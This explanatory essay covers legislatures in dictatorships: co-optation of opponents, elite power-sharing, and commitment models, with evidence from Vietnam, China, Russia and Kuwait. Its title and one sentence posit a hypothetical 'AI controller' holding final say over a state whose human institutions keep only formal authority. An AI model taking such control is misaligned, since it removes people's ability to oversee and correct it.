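# Legislatures in authoritarian regimes: co-optation, elite power-sharing and the case of an AI controller

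## Legislatures in dictatorships and why they need explaining

An authoritarian legislature is a national assembly in a state whose rulers cannot lose power through free and competitive elections. Such a state is an authoritarian regime, or dictatorship, whether a party, an army, a royal family or one person runs it. Its assembly usually looks a lot like a democratic one, with deputies, committees, a budget debate and a constitution that may call it the highest organ of the state. But its deputies almost never block what the ruler wants.

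Most dictatorships have a legislature, and the share has grown since the Cold War. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of the research, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) report that 78% of authoritarian regimes had at least one legislative chamber in 1945–1989, and 92% did after 1990. Ruling parties were less common, at 68% in both periods. Military regimes are the main exception, but even they had an assembly in 48% of their post-Cold War years, according to a count by Joseph Wright that Malesky and Schuler (2010) cite in *Nodding or Needling*, their study of Vietnam's National Assembly.

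China's National People's Congress (NPC) has never voted down a bill, report, budget, plan or nomination, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the Chinese legislature. When Malesky and Schuler wrote, Vietnam's Assembly had never vetoed a law and had only twice defeated a Communist Party nominee for a leadership or ministerial post. Given these records, it is odd that both states keep paying for elections, staff, halls and long agendas. The political scientist Jennifer Gandhi inferred that if legislatures were only window dressing, dictators would not lavish resources on them, and much of the later research starts from this inference.

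On its own, that inference is weaker than it looks. Rulers also spend heavily on parades and palaces, and an assembly may be worth the expense as decoration. The expense suggests that somebody finds the assembly useful, but not what they use it for. Legal necessity doesn't settle the matter either. In Table.Briefings' *Changhao Wei* (2025), an interviewer asks Wei, the legal scholar at Yale who runs NPC Observer, why the Party stages such a large event every year. Part of Wei's answer is that only the NPC can approve the state budget and formally confirm a change of leadership. That is true under China's constitution, but the Party leads the state that wrote the constitution and could presumably have arranged a less expensive procedure.

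A better reason to be puzzled is that assemblies can be dangerous to a regime. Brazil's generals kept Congress open after taking power in 1964 and rigged the rules to give themselves a majority. In December 1968 Congress nonetheless refused to lift the immunity of Marcio Moreira Alves, a deputy who had suggested in a speech that Brazilian women avoid soldiers until democracy returned. Scott Desposato describes what followed in Jensen's *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* (2012), a collection of short statements by specialists. The regime expelled and jailed opposition members and in effect shut Congress for several years, but the generals still wanted a legislature for some purposes and called brief votes to approve a new president and a new constitution.

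### Buying support and sharing power

Most explanations start from the fact that dictators do not rule alone. The people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, such as generals, party leaders and regional bosses, make up the ruling coalition. Much of the debate about legislatures concerns what a ruler gives these people and outsiders who could make trouble. An AI controller, a hypothetical AI system with the final say over a state whose human institutions keep their formal authority, might not need a ruling coalition.

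Suppose a merchant owns the warehouses at a port and could pay for a strike. Every year the ruler gives the merchant an import licence, and the merchant stays out of politics. This is co-optation, which means winning the acquiescence of a possible opponent with benefits or limited influence. The licence is an example of what political scientists call spoils, or rents, the private benefits of holding office or being close to it. It is a pure spoils transfer because this year's licence gives the merchant no way to insist on next year's. If the ruler gives the next one to a cousin, the merchant can only complain or plan a strike.

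A general wants a share of the customs revenue. The ruler agrees and also lets the general's officers run the customs house. The ruler now cannot stop the payments without first removing armed men from the building. Meng and colleagues reserve the term "power-sharing" for deals like this one, which divide spoils and also shift power, so that breaking them hurts the ruler. The ruler's promise has become a credible commitment, meaning one that others can believe because the ruler would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. But the deal puts the ruler at risk, because officers who can defend a customs house may also be able to seize the palace.

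Meng and colleagues criticise most earlier definitions of power-sharing for covering the distribution of spoils but not its enforcement. In Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, for example, citizens get well-paid public jobs and in return forgo political organisation. This arrangement distributes a great deal of money without constraining the ruler.

A seat in a legislature could give the merchant only a benefit or also a share of power. A deputy's seat that comes with a salary, a car and the chance to meet ministers is a benefit, like the licence. The merchant gains some power as well if the seat is on a committee whose consent the customs tariff really does require, so that the ruler would have to suspend the assembly publicly to get around it. The constitution may describe both seats in the same words. Much also depends on the ruler. Under personalist rule,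 where one person has escaped the control of party, army and allies, even the general's officers might not keep the customs house for long.

A rubber-stamp legislature, such as China's full congress, approves what the ruler submits with little or no change. A semi-active legislature, such as Vietnam's National Assembly, questions ministers or amends bills but does not threaten the ruler's hold on power.

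### Vietnam's National Assembly

Vietnam is a one-party state, and the Communist Party decides much about who will sit in the National Assembly before anyone votes. On 15 March 2026, voters filled 500 seats from 863 candidates (Viet Nam News, *Voter turnout in general election hits record high*, 2026). With 182 constituencies (AVPI, *Summary Vietnams 16th National Assembly Election*, 2026), the average ballot had four or five candidates for two or three seats. Each voter can choose as many candidates as there are seats. Voters can therefore reject someone, but only one or two candidates on each ballot have to lose.

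Candidates reach the ballot by two main routes. Central state and Party bodies in Hanoi nominate and vet some of them, then send them to run in the provinces, sometimes in places they have never visited. Provincial electoral commissions nominate the others. The Vietnamese Fatherland Front, an umbrella organisation that the Party created, organises these commissions. A central election board tells each province what types of people it wants, and the province picks the individuals, often local officials, doctors or business people. Candidates can also nominate themselves, but none who did so won in 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *16th NA election affirms strong political awareness, civic responsibility, social consensus*. The elected deputies included 214 central nominees and 286 local ones, and only 18 deputies came from outside the Party.

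Vietnam's leadership expects its own nominees to win and arranges the ballots to help them. For the 2007 election, Malesky and Schuler scored the standing of rival candidates on an 11-point scale. The rivals of top leaders, such as the president and prime minister, averaged about 1.7, those of lesser central nominees 3.5, and those of local nominees close to 5. Even so, 12 of the 165 central nominees (about 7%) lost that year, which was unprecedented and caused some soul-searching among election officials. In 2026, only two of 216 (under 1%) lost.

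While elections have become safer for the centre, the Assembly has become more professional. Before the 1992 constitution, deputies only turned up for the sessions. Legislation in 2002 required at least a quarter of them to serve full-time. The share later reached roughly 30%, and officials projected 40% for the Assembly elected in 2026. Most full-time deputies nominated by the centre work in Hanoi, where they sit on the standing committee or head the committees that draft and amend laws. Full-time local nominees run offices in their provinces and take petitions from voters. Part-time deputies keep their other careers, mostly in the state. In 2007, 45% of all deputies came from the central or provincial bureaucracy and another 12% from the Party apparatus.

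The Assembly holds two regular sessions a year. The session that closed on 21 November 2026 lasted 27 days and produced 38 laws, and 491 of the 494 deputies voting backed its closing resolution (VietNamNet, *16th National Assembly concludes second session*, 2026). It included the new Assembly's first query session, a sitting in which deputies question ministers, often on live television. The finance and science ministers were due to answer on 12 November (Viet Nam News, *Lawmakers to quiz finance, science ministers in live session on November 12*, 2026). Some deputies use these sittings to criticise ministers, and many never speak. The query sessions and the committees' habit of rewriting bills without rejecting them are the main grounds for calling the Assembly semi-active.

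### China's National People's Congress

China's congress is far larger and meets far less. It began its five-year term in 2023 with 2,977 deputies. Just before its annual session in March 2026 it had 2,878, after the removal of 19 members, nine of them military officers (Associated Press, *19 deputies of China's legislature, including 9 military officers, removed*, 2026). By November 2026 it had 2,839.

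Ordinary voters do not elect the deputies to China's National People's Congress. Provincial people's congresses choose most of them, and the army and armed police send their own delegations. Wei tells Table.Briefings that the central leadership selects the deputies who hold important central posts, while provincial authorities pick others for political loyalty and competence. Some deputies are celebrities or business leaders, but more than a third are Party or government officials.

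The whole body meets once a year, normally for around ten days in March. The 2026 session ran from 5 to 12 March, and 2,765 deputies attended the opening, according to CCTV+'s *China's national legislature starts annual session* (2026). That many people could not write many laws in eight days. Before approving the documents, deputies discuss them in smaller groups, where they sometimes obtain limited changes. They can also pass on citizens' requests about housing, transport, healthcare and other matters that are not politically sensitive.

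Most legislating happens in the Standing Committee, a body of about 170 members that the full congress elects. It meets roughly every two months for three to five days and normally considers a bill at three sessions before voting. This process takes about ten months on average. Its chairman, Zhao, told deputies that over the previous year the committee had considered 40 draft laws, interpretations and decisions and adopted 24, including six new laws and 14 revised ones (*Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, 2026).

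The Standing Committee is less clearly a rubber stamp. Only one bill has failed there, an amendment to the Highway Law, and the committee has indefinitely shelved four others, most recently in 2017. Drafts can also change a lot before they pass. NPC Observer notes that a 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations was markedly milder than the draft the committee received. But the Party under Xi Jinping has insisted that the committee seek the leadership's instructions on major questions, and recent votes on politically important bills have tended to be unanimous. The label "semi-active" probably fitted the committee better in 2012 than it does now.

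The committee also handles personnel. On 6 November 2026 it gave 12 former provincial Party chiefs and governors posts in the legislature's leadership ranks, a move described in AsiaOne's *China shifts former provincial leaders to legislature in 'soft retirement'* (2026). The same day it confirmed the departure of nine deputies. Provincial bodies had recalled four of them and the other five had resigned, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会公告 〔十四届〕第二十号* (2026). For a retired governor, the post looks like a pure spoils transfer, and the nine departures suggest that a seat gives its holder little protection.

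### From Cuba to Malaysia

Dictatorships differ in how much electoral competition they allow. In Cuba's 2008 election, each seat had one candidate, a national commission had to approve every nominee, and every winner received at least 84% of the vote. Malaysia was at the opposite end until 2018, when the ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, lost power. Opposition parties there competed in mostly two-candidate races and held substantial blocs of seats, limiting the coalition to 62% of the chamber in 2008. Vietnam is between the two, since candidates compete but the authorities vet them first. China is closer to Cuba, at least in its full congress.

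Holding seats in the legislature does not guarantee an opposition influence over laws, however. Thomas Pepinsky, another contributor to Jensen's collection, points out that Malaysia's ministries and ruling parties worked out the important policies, while opposition deputies mostly used the floor to criticise. Vietnam has no opposition party, but a member of one of its legislative committees may well change more clauses than a Malaysian opposition leader did. A single scale from weak to strong therefore hides the difference between competition for seats and influence over bills.

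The 92% figure only counts chambers, so it gives Cuba's the same weight as Malaysia's. Malesky and Schuler make the same objection to much of the cross-national research, which usually records only whether a country has a legislature and so cannot distinguish a body that meets for a week from one whose full-time committees rewrite bills.

Scholars have offered four main accounts of what rulers gain from keeping a legislature. The first is that seats and small policy concessions buy off people who might otherwise organise against the regime. The second is that a legislature makes bargains within the ruling coalition credible, because it gives elites rules to point to and a place to act together if the ruler cheats. The third is that deputies and elections help the ruler learn about local grievances and bad officials that subordinates would rather hide. The fourth is that lopsided elections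 and assembly votes persuade potential challengers that the regime is too strong to be worth fighting.

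## The view that legislatures buy off opponents

The co-optation theory is mainly about people outside the ruling coalition, such as preachers, union organisers and factory owners, whose followers or money could help or hurt the regime. Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, argue that rulers let such people into a legislature to give them a stake in the ruler's survival. Rulers handle rivals within the elite separately, in smaller bodies such as a royal council, a junta or a politburo.

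### How the bargain works

Outsiders may rebel or refuse to cooperate. Even a purely selfish ruler wants bankers to lend, farmers to grow food and scientists to do research, because the regime depends on what they produce. A ruler with oil or copper to export needs them less. Force cannot always secure this cooperation. Gandhi and Przeworski cite Fernando Henrique Cardoso's remark that Latin America's military regimes could concentrate on crushing subversive groups but were less good at controlling universities, or even their own bureaucracies.

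The size of the ruler's offer depends on what the outsiders could expect from fighting. Suppose a movement has a one-in-five chance of toppling the ruler, and would gain 100 if it won and lose 10 if it failed. On average, rebellion is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, so an offer worth 13 should be enough to prevent it. If the army wavers and the odds improve to two in five, rebellion is worth 34, and the old offer is far too low. By this reasoning, a stronger threat should call for larger concessions.

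A ruler can offer opponents spoils or policy concessions. In Gandhi and Przeworski's (2006) formal model, the ruler offers more of both when the threat of rebellion grows. When the ruler needs more cooperation, policy concessions grow and spoils shrink. A rough intuition for the second result is that a ruler cannot bribe every farmer and banker in the country, but a policy they like reaches all of them.

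A ruler can hand out spoils directly, without a legislature or a written rule. A policy concession has to become a rule that officials apply, so somebody must find out what the outsiders want, negotiate and draft the rule. Gandhi and Przeworski think a legislature suits this work because the ruler decides who gets in, and those inside can state demands without seeming to resist the regime. The two sides can compromise without much public scrutiny and then publish the agreement as law.

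A private bribe is a poor way to buy off an opposition movement. Suppose a religious movement is campaigning over what schools teach, and the ruler pays its leader to stop. The followers' children still have the same textbooks, and the leader can't tell anyone why the campaign ended. If the followers find out about the bribe, they may choose a new leader, and the ruler will have wasted the money. A new law on textbooks would give the leader a concession to show the followers.

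Buying off deputies carries a risk of exposure. In 2011 a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that someone had paid 17 million dinars, about $61 million, into a deputy's bank account. Investigators then examined other deputies' finances, and the outcry contributed to the assembly's dissolution, according to *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, a study of Kuwait's parliament (Tavana and York, 2025).

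A legislature also has risks for the ruler. Brazil's Congress refused to lift Moreira Alves's immunity in 1968, after it had already rejected a tax bill and a trade bill from the generals, who had designed both of its parties. Gandhi and Przeworski regard Brazil as an aberration, since autocrats on average get more than 96% of their initiatives through. They concede that this figure leaves out changes that groups win before a bill reaches the floor. A legislature that settles everything in advance could therefore have the same approval rate as one with no influence.

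### Policy and patronage in Jordan

King Hussein of Jordan offered the Muslim Brotherhood, a moderate Islamist movement, influence over educational and social policy in exchange for cooperating with the regime. This is the theory's model case, because the Brotherhood had a large following and cared about state policy, so paying its leaders would not have worked as well. Poland's communists hoped to win the cooperation of Catholic groups in a similar way. Edward Gierek, the former party leader, said in 1990 that he had intended to give Catholics a quarter of the seats in parliament to broaden the regime's political base.

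The political scientist Ellen Lust-Okar describes elections in Jordan as mostly a competition over patronage. Voters don't expect parliament to make policy, so they look for a candidate, often a relative, who can get them a government job or speed up a permit. Deputies can do this because a seat gives them access to ministers and officials. Candidates on good terms with the government can deliver more, so voters have a reason to elect people the palace finds acceptable. Families then compete with each other for access and have less reason to unite against the king.

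In Lust-Okar's account of Jordan, the regime uses the legislature to buy acquiescence without conceding any policy. Indonesians under Soeharto had a saying about this kind of deputy, which Thomas Pepinsky translates in Jensen's collection as "show up, sit down, shut up, get paid". Such a seat gives its holder little besides spoils. The Brotherhood got more than spoils because it had influence over schools, though the king could presumably have taken that influence back.

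### Which dictators let parties in

If rulers use legislatures to co-opt opponents, those who face stronger opposition or need more cooperation should allow more parties into them. Gandhi and Przeworski tested this on 139 countries between 1946 and 1996, with one observation for each country in each year of authoritarian rule, 3,518 in all. They sorted these into three groups: no party in a legislature, a single party, or at least two parties that ran separately in elections. (The single-party group includes 183 cases with a party but no legislature, on the ground that party bodies did a legislature's work.)

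Gandhi and Przeworski then tried to predict how many parties a ruler would allow from the ruler's circumstances. Rulers of countries that depended on mineral exports allowed fewer parties, as expected. Civilian rulers allowed more than generals did, and generals more than monarchs. Gandhi and Przeworski's explanation is that a general already has an army to govern with and a king has a court, whereas a civilian has to build an organisation. Rulers also allowed more parties if they had inherited them, if earlier rulers had often fallen, or if more of the world's other countries were democracies. Those who allowed fewer parties than would be expected in their circumstances tended to lose power sooner. Gandhi's *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008) extended the research to 2002 and added case studies of Kuwait, Morocco and Ecuador.

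The model puts 63% of the observations in the right group, compared with 37% for always guessing the most common group. Some of this improvement may have little to do with strategy. The measure of inherited parties is the group the country was in under the previous ruler, and institutions tend to persist whether or not anyone finds them useful. The share of democracies in the world is also ambiguous. Gandhi and Przeworski use it as a sign that the opposition is stronger, because foreign pressure makes repression harder, but a ruler might also let in a few tame parties as window dressing to please foreign lenders. Gandhi and Przeworski write that they are far from certain their measures capture what the theory is about.

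### Opposition posts and protest in Russia's regions

Counting parties can't show whether co-opted politicians do anything in return. In *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, Reuter and Robertson (2015) examined whether they help reduce protest. They argue that legislatures give opposition leaders chances to enrich themselves, and that in exchange these leaders stop bringing their supporters out to protest. They reject the idea that legislatures calm opponents mainly by representing them.

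One study combined data on who held leadership posts in 83 Russian regional legislatures with two new datasets on opposition protest. These posts, such as committee chairs and deputy speakerships, are worth more to an ambitious politician than an ordinary seat. A simple majority could usually grant or withdraw them, and the ruling party, United Russia, usually had one, so an opposition leader who organised a large demonstration could quickly lose the post. Regions where opposition figures held such posts had fewer protests.

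Regions within Russia are easier to compare than countries because they share a president and a national constitution. But United Russia did not hand out posts at random. It may have rewarded politicians who were already cooperative, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect of the posts. The effect would be understated if the party instead offered posts where it most feared trouble, which is also possible. Fewer protests in a region also do not show that the regime will last longer, and Reuter and Robertson say only that co-optation may help with that.

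In the wave of protest after the December 2011 national election, two of the parliamentary opposition parties, the Liberal Democrats and Just Russia, protested less where their leaders had been given more, but the Communists' protests had little to do with what their leaders held. *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, by Buckles, also examined conflicts that parties started with governments, and found that political appointments reduced a party's mobilisation. The general effect therefore seems believable, but a party with a committed membership may be harder to buy off through its leaders.

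### Votes in Kuwait's National Assembly

Tavana and York object that Gandhi and Przeworski treat the mere presence of parties in a legislature as evidence of co-optation. Deputies with seats also have votes, and a ruler who needs those votes still has to get them. So Tavana and York looked for co-optation inside the legislature.

Kuwait is a good place to look because its ministers' votes reveal what the regime wanted, which outsiders can only guess in most dictatorships. The hereditary ruler, the Emir, appoints the cabinet as he likes, but during the period studied, laws needed the approval of an assembly with 50 elected deputies. (The Emir suspended it in May 2024.) Ministers voted alongside the deputies, and since 1963 they had never split between yes and no on the final vote on a law.

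The study covers 2,693 final votes on laws passed between 1963 and 2016. Elected deputies sided with the ministers in 92% of the votes they cast. In 26 of the final votes, about 1%, the assembly passed a law that the ministers opposed, most often one on welfare or social spending.

Tavana and York could not observe secret payments, so they used oil revenue as a stand-in for the spoils available to the regime. Oil brought in an average of 91% of government revenue between 1993 and 2015, and its price moves largely for reasons outside Kuwait. When oil revenue was one standard deviation (a typical swing) higher, deputies voted with the ministers 2.3 percentage points more often. They measured policy concessions by counting the ministers from a deputy's own ideological group, such as one of the Islamist movements. Each additional minister from the group was associated with a 1.6-point increase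 in how often the deputy voted with the ministers. Deputies already voted with the ministers about 92% of the time, so either of these small increases would remove a fifth or more of the dissent.

A cabinet seat could work as a bribe or as a way of keeping colleagues in line, without any change in policy. Deputies were no more loyal when their minister was in the room, which counts against the idea that the minister's job was to round up votes. They were 5.3 points more loyal when the bill fell within their minister's own field, which suggests that the minister had shaped the bill to the group's liking before it reached the floor. Deputies with an ideological affiliation also responded less than half as strongly to oil revenue as others did, as one would expect if they cared more about policy.

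Some of these concessions are documented in Kuwait. In 1996 Islamist deputies worked with the cabinet to pass a law ending co-education at Kuwait University, after the government had repeatedly opposed efforts to segregate the sexes. In 2008 the Emir's government gave the public works and municipal portfolios to a member of a Shia Islamist group. Observers speculated that he would issue more permits for Shia congregation halls and that the group's deputies would support the cabinet in return.

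The evidence on policy seems stronger than the evidence on spoils. High oil prices give the regime more money for bribes, but they also pay for generous budgets that a deputy might support without being bribed. Tavana and York control for inflation to separate spoils from general prosperity, but this doesn't separate the effect of spoils from that of generous budgets. Their data also contain only laws that passed. The speaker usually kept doomed bills off the floor, so the worst failures of co-optation are missing.

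Legislators can vote with ministers without staying loyal to the regime. Kuwait's rulers bought many votes but still struggled to work with the assembly. After it reopened in 1992, only two assemblies served their full four-year terms.

### Objections to the theory

Malesky and Schuler report that the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni objects to the spoils version of the theory because it doesn't explain why a ruler would enrich an opponent who might turn violent. The merchant with the import licence could save the profits and pay for a longer strike.

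A ruler can reduce this danger by providing benefits gradually and in forms that are easy to withdraw, like the Russian committee posts. Policy concessions such as a textbook law are safer in one respect, since opponents can't use them to buy weapons, although a movement that influences schools may find recruits there. These replies seem good enough to explain why rulers take the risk, but they make it harder to explain why opponents accept, since opponents should put less trust in benefits that are easy to withdraw. An opposition that stands down may also lose the ability to bring people out again, and then the ruler has less reason to keep providing the benefits. Magaloni's own *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) uses a simple game to argue that sharing power in a dictatorship is harder than theories of immediate concessions and payments assume, and it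 names Gandhi and Przeworski's among them.

Malesky and Schuler raise a different problem, which is that the theory gives little guidance on whom a regime is co-opting when it bans opposition parties. Where those parties hold seats, as in Malaysia, the answer is fairly clear. In China, Cuba or Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which banned them, the targets could be local notables, religious and ethnic leaders, or business people. The theory then risks becoming impossible to refute, because almost any deputy represents somebody.

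A defender can answer that banning parties does not remove the groups a regime worries about. A single party can absorb many of them, and a seat may still be valuable to, for example, a Chinese business owner whose firm profits from it. This answer works less well in Vietnam. Malesky and Schuler point out that deputies there earn little compared with other officials and have little say over the budget, so the Assembly has few spoils to offer. If it co-opts anyone, it must do so mainly by giving them influence over policy, and deputies should then speak up for people outside the leadership.

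Courtenay Conrad notes in Jensen's collection that powerful groups often refuse to take part in authoritarian legislatures and win more valuable concessions from outside, though they face more repression. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the most dangerous outsiders should get the most generous places in the legislature. The opponents who did join may also have been the easiest to satisfy, which affects how to read the evidence from the legislatures they joined.

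Carles Boix and Milan Svolik, who study how dictators share power with their allies, ask why a bargain should need an institution. A ruler could invite the Muslim Brotherhood to the palace, agree on the school curriculum and issue a decree. Indonesia under Soeharto worked much like this. Pepinsky writes that people who wanted to influence policy sought access to Soeharto or his circle, while the legislature passed whatever the government proposed. Presidents could also issue decisions with the force of law, so they could publish a concession without the legislature.

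Gandhi and Przeworski answer that a legislature lets groups make demands openly without seeming disloyal. That may matter a lot where invitations to meet the ruler are rare or frightening, but it doesn't explain Indonesia.

Kuwait suggests a better answer. The cabinet needed the assembly's approval for each law, so deputies could demand something in return for their votes on every bill, and a group that felt cheated could vote against the next one. Many regimes have a formal rule like this. In 2020, 55 of 87 authoritarian regimes always required legislative approval for laws, according to data that Tavana and York take from the Varieties of Democracy project, which rates political institutions around the world.

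But this explains how a ruler gets along with a legislature that already has a vote worth buying, not why the ruler gave it one. Boix and Svolik look for the reason in the ruler's relations with allies, who need a way to check that the ruler is keeping their deal.

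## The view that legislatures make power-sharing among elites credible

Suppose a ruler promises a group of generals and regional bosses two-fifths of the country's copper revenue in return for their support, then keeps all of it the next year. The allies have nobody to enforce the promise, because a court that could make the ruler pay would have power over the whole regime, and the ruler and the allies wanted that power for themselves. This is called the commitment problem, and it hurts the ruler too, because allies who expect the ruler to cheat them have little reason to stay loyal.

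Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the allies usually don't see the accounts that the ruler sees. If the ruler reports that copper sales have collapsed, the allies get nothing, whether there is really nothing to share or the ruler is lying.

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that legislatures, parties and advisory councils ease both difficulties, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Unlike Gandhi and Przeworski, who had outsiders such as the Muslim Brotherhood in mind, Boix and Svolik focus on people who already belong to the ruling coalition or are about to join it. They think a seat is valuable to these people largely because of what they can learn from holding it.

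### How many allies have to defect

Boix and Svolik's 2009 draft of the article contains a model in which a country's total power is 1. The ruler holds a share λ (lambda), and the rest belongs to notables, who have influence in their own areas but little nationally. Governing requires a share κ (kappa), so a ruler with less than κ must recruit notables as allies to make up the difference, κ − λ.

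Set κ at 0.6 and give the ruler 0.2. The ruler recruits allies worth 0.4, which leaves notables worth another 0.4 outside the coalition. These outsiders would need 0.6 to govern without the ruler. They are 0.2 short and can only get it from the ruler's allies, so half of the allies would have to change sides. In general the outsiders hold 1 − κ and are 2κ − 1 short, and the fraction of allies who must defect is

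ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

A ruler who holds 0.3 needs allies who together hold only 0.3, and two-thirds of them would have to defect to replace the ruler. If the ruler holds 0.4, all of the allies would have to defect. Above 0.4, the notables together hold less than 0.6, so they can't replace the ruler even if they all agree, although the ruler still needs some of them to govern. Above 0.6, the ruler needs no allies.

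Each ally has to decide whether to join a rebellion without knowing who else will. A loyal ally receives a payment b if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. A rebel receives whatever the challenger offered, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. Boix and Svolik assume that each ally hears a slightly different private account of the offer, which is realistic because people have to discuss replacing a dictator in secret. They show that an ally will rebel only if the offer seems worth more than ρ*(b + r).

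The fraction ρ* appears in this formula because of what an undecided ally believes about the others. This ally can't tell whether the rest have heard better or worse offers, and so treats every turnout, from none of the allies to all of them, as equally likely. The rebellion then seems to have a one-in-two chance of failing if half the allies must defect for it to succeed, and a two-in-three chance if two-thirds must.

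Suppose the punishment is 1 and half the allies must defect. An ally whom the ruler pays 1 will rebel only for an offer above 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, while an ally whom the ruler has paid nothing will rebel for any offer above 0.5. Cheating allies therefore makes rebellion more likely. Cheating is safer for a stronger ruler, because when two-thirds of the allies must defect, even an unpaid ally will rebel only for an offer above 0.67.

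### Why it helps to open the accounts

In the model, the spoils of government are worth 1 in a good year, which occurs with probability π, and nothing in a crisis. The ruler promises each ally β for each unit of power the ally holds. If β = 1 and the allies together hold 0.4 units of power, an honest ruler pays out 0.4 in a good year and keeps 0.6. A dishonest ruler keeps everything but may face a rebellion, which succeeds with probability φ.

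Without a council or chamber, the allies can't tell whether a reported crisis is real. If they excused a missed payment whenever the ruler reported a crisis, the ruler would report one every year. So they have to consider rebelling whenever the ruler doesn't pay, even if the ruler is telling the truth. If one year in five is a crisis, the allies rebel each time, and half of rebellions succeed, an honest ruler has a 10% chance of losing office each year. This risk also gives the ruler less reason to be honest.

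A body that reviews government revenue and spending could prevent these needless rebellions. If it confirms that the money isn't there, the allies can wait out the bad year. They need to rebel only if the ruler withholds money that exists or stops the body from working, and they would notice either. The body needs no soldiers or veto, because it only has to help the allies reserve their threat for a ruler who is actually cheating.

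The benefit depends on how much the ruler cares about the future, which the discount factor δ measures. At δ = 0.65, spoils of 100 next year are worth 65 to the ruler now. If this ruler keeps the deal, the expected stream of present and future spoils is worth about 1.37 with an institution and 1.16 without one. Cheating brings in an extra 0.4 immediately but puts half of next year's stream at risk. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.65 × 1.37, or about 0.45, with an institution, but only about 0.38 without one. The ruler therefore keeps the deal only if there is an institution.

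Writing μ for the allies' power, κ − λ, the ruler complies with an institution in place if

δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + φπ(1 − μβ)]

and without one if

δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + φ(π − μβ)]

The values below give the minimum patience when κ = 0.6, β = 1 and π = 0.8, for illustrative chances of a successful rebellion.

| Ruler's power (λ) | Allies who must defect (ρ*) | Chance that rebellion succeeds (φ) | Patience needed with an institution | Patience needed without one |
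|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The second threshold is always higher than the first, so some rulers will keep a deal only if an institution is in place. A ruler with a patience of 0.65 is one of them when λ is 0.2, but cheats with or without an institution when λ is 0.3. Opening the accounts doesn't help much if the allies can do little about what they find.

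The second row depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of a successful rebellion drops from 0.5 to 0.2. A stronger ruler also has fewer allies to pay, so he gains less by cheating them. If the chance had stayed at 0.5, the patience needed with an institution would have fallen to 0.52, and the deal would have become easier to keep. The deal becomes harder to keep only if the chance falls below about 0.32. Boix and Svolik acknowledge in a footnote that the overall effect of the ruler's power is ambiguous. Their main prediction, that institutions break down when power shifts towards the ruler, therefore holds only if the weaker threat of rebellion outweighs the smaller wage bill. They support this prediction with the history of Stalin's Politburo and with data on when dictatorships have legislatures.

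The model fits some institutions better than others. Boix and Svolik group politburos, juntas, party committees and parliaments together because all of them bring the ruler and the allies together under known rules. But a dozen generals who want to inspect the copper accounts could do so in a small committee and wouldn't need 500 deputies or a national election. A large assembly might make sense if the allies are numerous and scattered, or if it has a budget committee with access to the books. China's full congress, which meets for one short session a year, seems less likely to catch the ruler hiding money.

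Boix and Svolik also assume, for simplicity, that the institution fully reveals the size of the spoils. They say the reasoning is similar when the institution gives only an imperfect signal. This seems right as long as the signal is honest, but a ruler who can lie to allies about copper sales may also be able to give a committee false figures.

### Rules and guns

Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways of enforcing a power-sharing deal. Under one, institutional enforcement, the ruler gives allies control over some decisions and would suffer consequences for taking it back. For example, after 1688 the English Parliament voted budgets for one year at a time, and the previous year's budget did not continue by default. Parliament also controlled the money for the army. A king who broke the bargain would soon have been short of funds, even if nobody was ready to rebel.

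Courts can sometimes constrain rulers too. The Democratic Party ran the states of the American South as one-party regimes from the 1890s to the 1960s, but those states were still subject to the federal constitution. When the Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, they could not have defied the ruling without serious consequences. A national dictator's allies can seldom rely on a court in this way, because the Supreme Court's authority came from outside the Southern regimes, and a national dictator usually has no higher government to answer to.

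The allies of most dictators therefore face what Meng and colleagues call a Catch-22. The ruler wants to use an institution to make a promise believable, but nobody believes the promise because the institution is weak. The ruler can easily close the assembly or fill it with followers. Robert Powell, one of Meng's co-authors, has modelled a deal that would give an ally a permanent share of the budget if the deal became established. The ruler can agree to the deal and immediately start undermining it, so the ally rejects the offer if the ruler is likely enough to succeed. In 2019, Sudan's army promised elections within 39 months, but no institution could enforce the promise, and the army was still in power in 2022.

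This is only a partial objection to Boix and Svolik, because they expect the allies, not the council, to enforce power-sharing by threatening to rebel. If the ruler shuts the council down, the allies learn that something is wrong. Meng and colleagues regard this arrangement as coercive enforcement that happens to use an institution. It avoids the Catch-22, but it doesn't help allies who have no force behind them.

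The economist Roger Myerson proposed a different use for a court or parliament. In his model, as Meng and colleagues describe it, a ruler depends on agents who take risks for the regime, such as fighting off invaders, and is tempted not to pay them once the danger has passed. If the agents can meet and talk, they all learn when the ruler cheats one of them, and they all know that the others have learned it, so cheating one amounts to cheating everybody. Boix and Svolik doubt that such shared expectations usually decide whether allies rebel, since the stakes are so high, and think that who holds power and what the ruler pays matter more. But the two accounts are compatible, because deputies who meet to discuss the budget could learn about both the money and each other's anger.

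A ruler can also make a promise credible by giving allies direct control of armed force. Some dictators leave the post of defence minister vacant or hold it themselves, but others appoint someone else, who then influences military appointments and deals directly with the officers who command troops. Such a minister can defend a share of the spoils without help from a legislature.

The danger is a coup, as with the general's officers in the customs house. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect. In northern Iraq, the Kurds' Peshmerga militia made it risky for Baghdad to break its promises of autonomy. When wars weakened the central government in 1991 and 2003, the same militia and the Kurds' existing regional government made it easier for the region to break away in practice.

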